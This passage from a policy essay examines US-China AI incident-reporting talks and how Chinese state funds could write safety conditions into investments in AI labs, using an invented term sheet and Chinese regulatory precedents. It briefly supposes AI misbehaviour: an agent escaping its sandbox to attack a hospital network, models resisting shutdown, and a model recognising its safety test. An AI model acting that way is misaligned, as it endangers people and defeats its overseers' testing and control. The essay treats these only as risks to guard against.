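The ministry had rejected a coordinated limit on the industry but had not told any company when to launch. After that, a Chinese lab could hardly join a slowdown with American companies, whoever its shareholders were. It could still delay its own model, as Zhipu had done for two weeks in August.

The two governments did agree on more modest measures. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They had opened talks on AI in May 2026, according to AI Safety in China, and their trade negotiators had discussed AI during economic consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

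*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official versions, which differ slightly. The White House called the subject "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and said the next exchange would take place "by November". The Chinese text said "in November" and kept "AI", although the White House said the two leaders had agreed on the new term, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports.

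Neither side agreed to slow down. Lee notes that before the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China felt the same.

Progress since then is hard to see. In October, *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (The Star, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said the two sides were discussing whether AI cooperation could come out of the leaders' November meeting in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But by November 17 nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). It appears that neither government had published any results from the November round by early December.

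The channel also depends on the labs. Suppose an agent that a Beijing lab is training escapes its sandbox and attacks a hospital network in Ohio. The lab will probably find out first. Before a Chinese official can warn Washington, someone at the lab has to recognise what happened and tell a regulator, and the regulator has to judge it serious enough to pass on. The governments' agreement covers only the warning to Washington, so the earlier steps depend on Chinese rules and on whatever the lab has promised about reporting accidents.

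A state shareholder could help here, because the lab would already know an official to call. It could also cause delays if the lab felt it had to consult the shareholder before telling anyone else. Thorbecke argues for direct channels between companies and researchers in the two countries, which would avoid some of this delay, though a Chinese lab would probably still want official permission before using one.

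A government can influence a lab's releases without owning shares in it, as the American government does with private companies. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* quotes a description of American policy since Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime for frontier models".

### An invented term sheet

A state fund that wanted more than a public pledge could put safety conditions in its investment contract. The term sheet, a short document written before the full contract, sets out the main conditions of the investment. In a hypothetical case, a city fund is about to invest 500 million yuan in a lab that publishes its models' weights, paying 300 million at signing and 200 million later.

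Before release, an outside tester checks whether each new flagship model helps with cyberattacks or pathogens and whether it resists shutdown. The fund gets the report at least 30 days before the lab publishes the weights. If the model exceeds an agreed limit, the lab must fix it and have it retested. The fund pays the remaining 200 million yuan when it receives the first report.

**Incident reports.** The lab tells the fund and a named regulator within 72 hours if a model escapes its test environment or attacks a real system, or if someone steals unreleased weights.

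**Protected delay.** If the tester finds that a model exceeds the limit, the lab can postpone the release by up to four months. The fund's deadline for a stock market listing moves back by the same amount.

| Condition | Who verifies it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | The outside tester, and anyone who compares the tested weights with the published ones | The lab picks a lenient tester, or the model recognises the test |
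| Incident reports | An auditor who samples the lab's logs, and employees with a protected right to speak up | Nobody notices the incident, or the lab calls it minor |
| Protected delay | The tester, who certifies the reason | Other investors keep their original deadlines |

The first condition is the easiest to enforce. The tester can compute a hash of the weights, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. When the lab publishes the weights, anyone can compute the hash again to check whether the lab released the model the tester examined. This doesn't work if the model stays on the lab's servers, because outsiders never see the file. The fund's leverage also shrinks once it has paid the last 200 million yuan, so the contract would need a penalty for later models.

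DeepSeek's arrangement with Concordia, which fixed the fee in advance, offers a model for paying the tester. City governments might also already be familiar with safety testing. *AI Policy in China* describes six provincial-level governments, including Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, whose policies on large models mainly promote development but also contain provisions on safety testing.

Incident reports are much harder to verify, because a lab that reports nothing may have had no incidents. The contract would also need its own list of incidents, because the guidelines TC260 issued in September 2025 for grading and responding to AI security incidents do not explicitly address frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. The fund's manager also has a motive to avoid learning about accidents, since a manager who receives a written report of one shares responsibility for what happens next.

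One careful investor may not be enough to protect the delay. Suppose the city's 500 million yuan is part of 2 billion yuan of shares that the lab sold on the redemption terms described earlier. Missing the listing date would then cost the lab 2.8 billion yuan. If only the city fund moves its deadline, the other investors can still demand 2.1 billion yuan on the original date. If all the investors move it, the lab owes about 53 million yuan in interest for the extra four months. The delay condition therefore belongs in the agreement that all the shareholders sign.

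The tester has to decide whether the delay qualifies, because a lab about to miss its listing date for ordinary reasons would be tempted to claim it had found a danger. The city's manager would also need written approval to move the deadline, as protection in a later audit.

### Precedents in other Chinese industries

Chinese financial regulators have already asked state lenders to include conditions of this kind in their contracts. Under the Green Credit Guidelines of 2012, banks lending to companies with major environmental or social risks had to require reports on those risks and state in the contract what the bank could do if a company broke its commitments. Banks could also suspend or stop payments if they found a serious hazard. A state fund that paid a lab in stages and withheld money after a failed test would therefore be using a method that Chinese banks know well. However, the banks'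 regulator told them to use it, and no regulator has told government funds to do the same for AI.

A fund that punished a lab for every incident could expect some real improvement in safety and some missing reports, judging by China's experience with workplace safety. In 2004, China gave each province ceilings on accidental deaths, and officials who exceeded them risked losing promotions. The economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found in *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017) that reported deaths clustered just below the ceilings, which suggests that officials manipulated the numbers. But deaths also seem to have fallen further in provinces with stronger safety incentives, so the scheme may have worked despite the cheating.

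The nearest precedent for a pause is nuclear power. Five days after the Fukushima accident began in March 2011, China's State Council suspended approvals for new nuclear plants and ordered safety checks. It did not resume approvals until October 2012, and the state-owned companies that ran the industry accepted the delay of about 19 months. This shows that state-owned companies will wait when the central government tells them to, but it is little evidence of whether a city fund would let a lab wait on its own judgement, before any accident had happened.

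The most worrying evidence comes from another study by Fisman and Wang, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), which compared workplace deaths at Chinese companies with and without political connections. A company usually counted as connected because a senior executive had held a government post. The death rate among workers was two to three times as high at connected companies. In years without a fatal accident, these companies also had fewer reports of major safety violations, which may mean that inspectors left them alone.

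The study suggests that state money could weaken a safety promise even if no investor ever opposed it, because regulators might check a well-connected lab less carefully. The difference in death rates was smaller in provinces where safety regulators had to meet safety targets to win promotion. However, executives' old government jobs differ from a state fund's shares, and a mine is a very different workplace from an AI lab.
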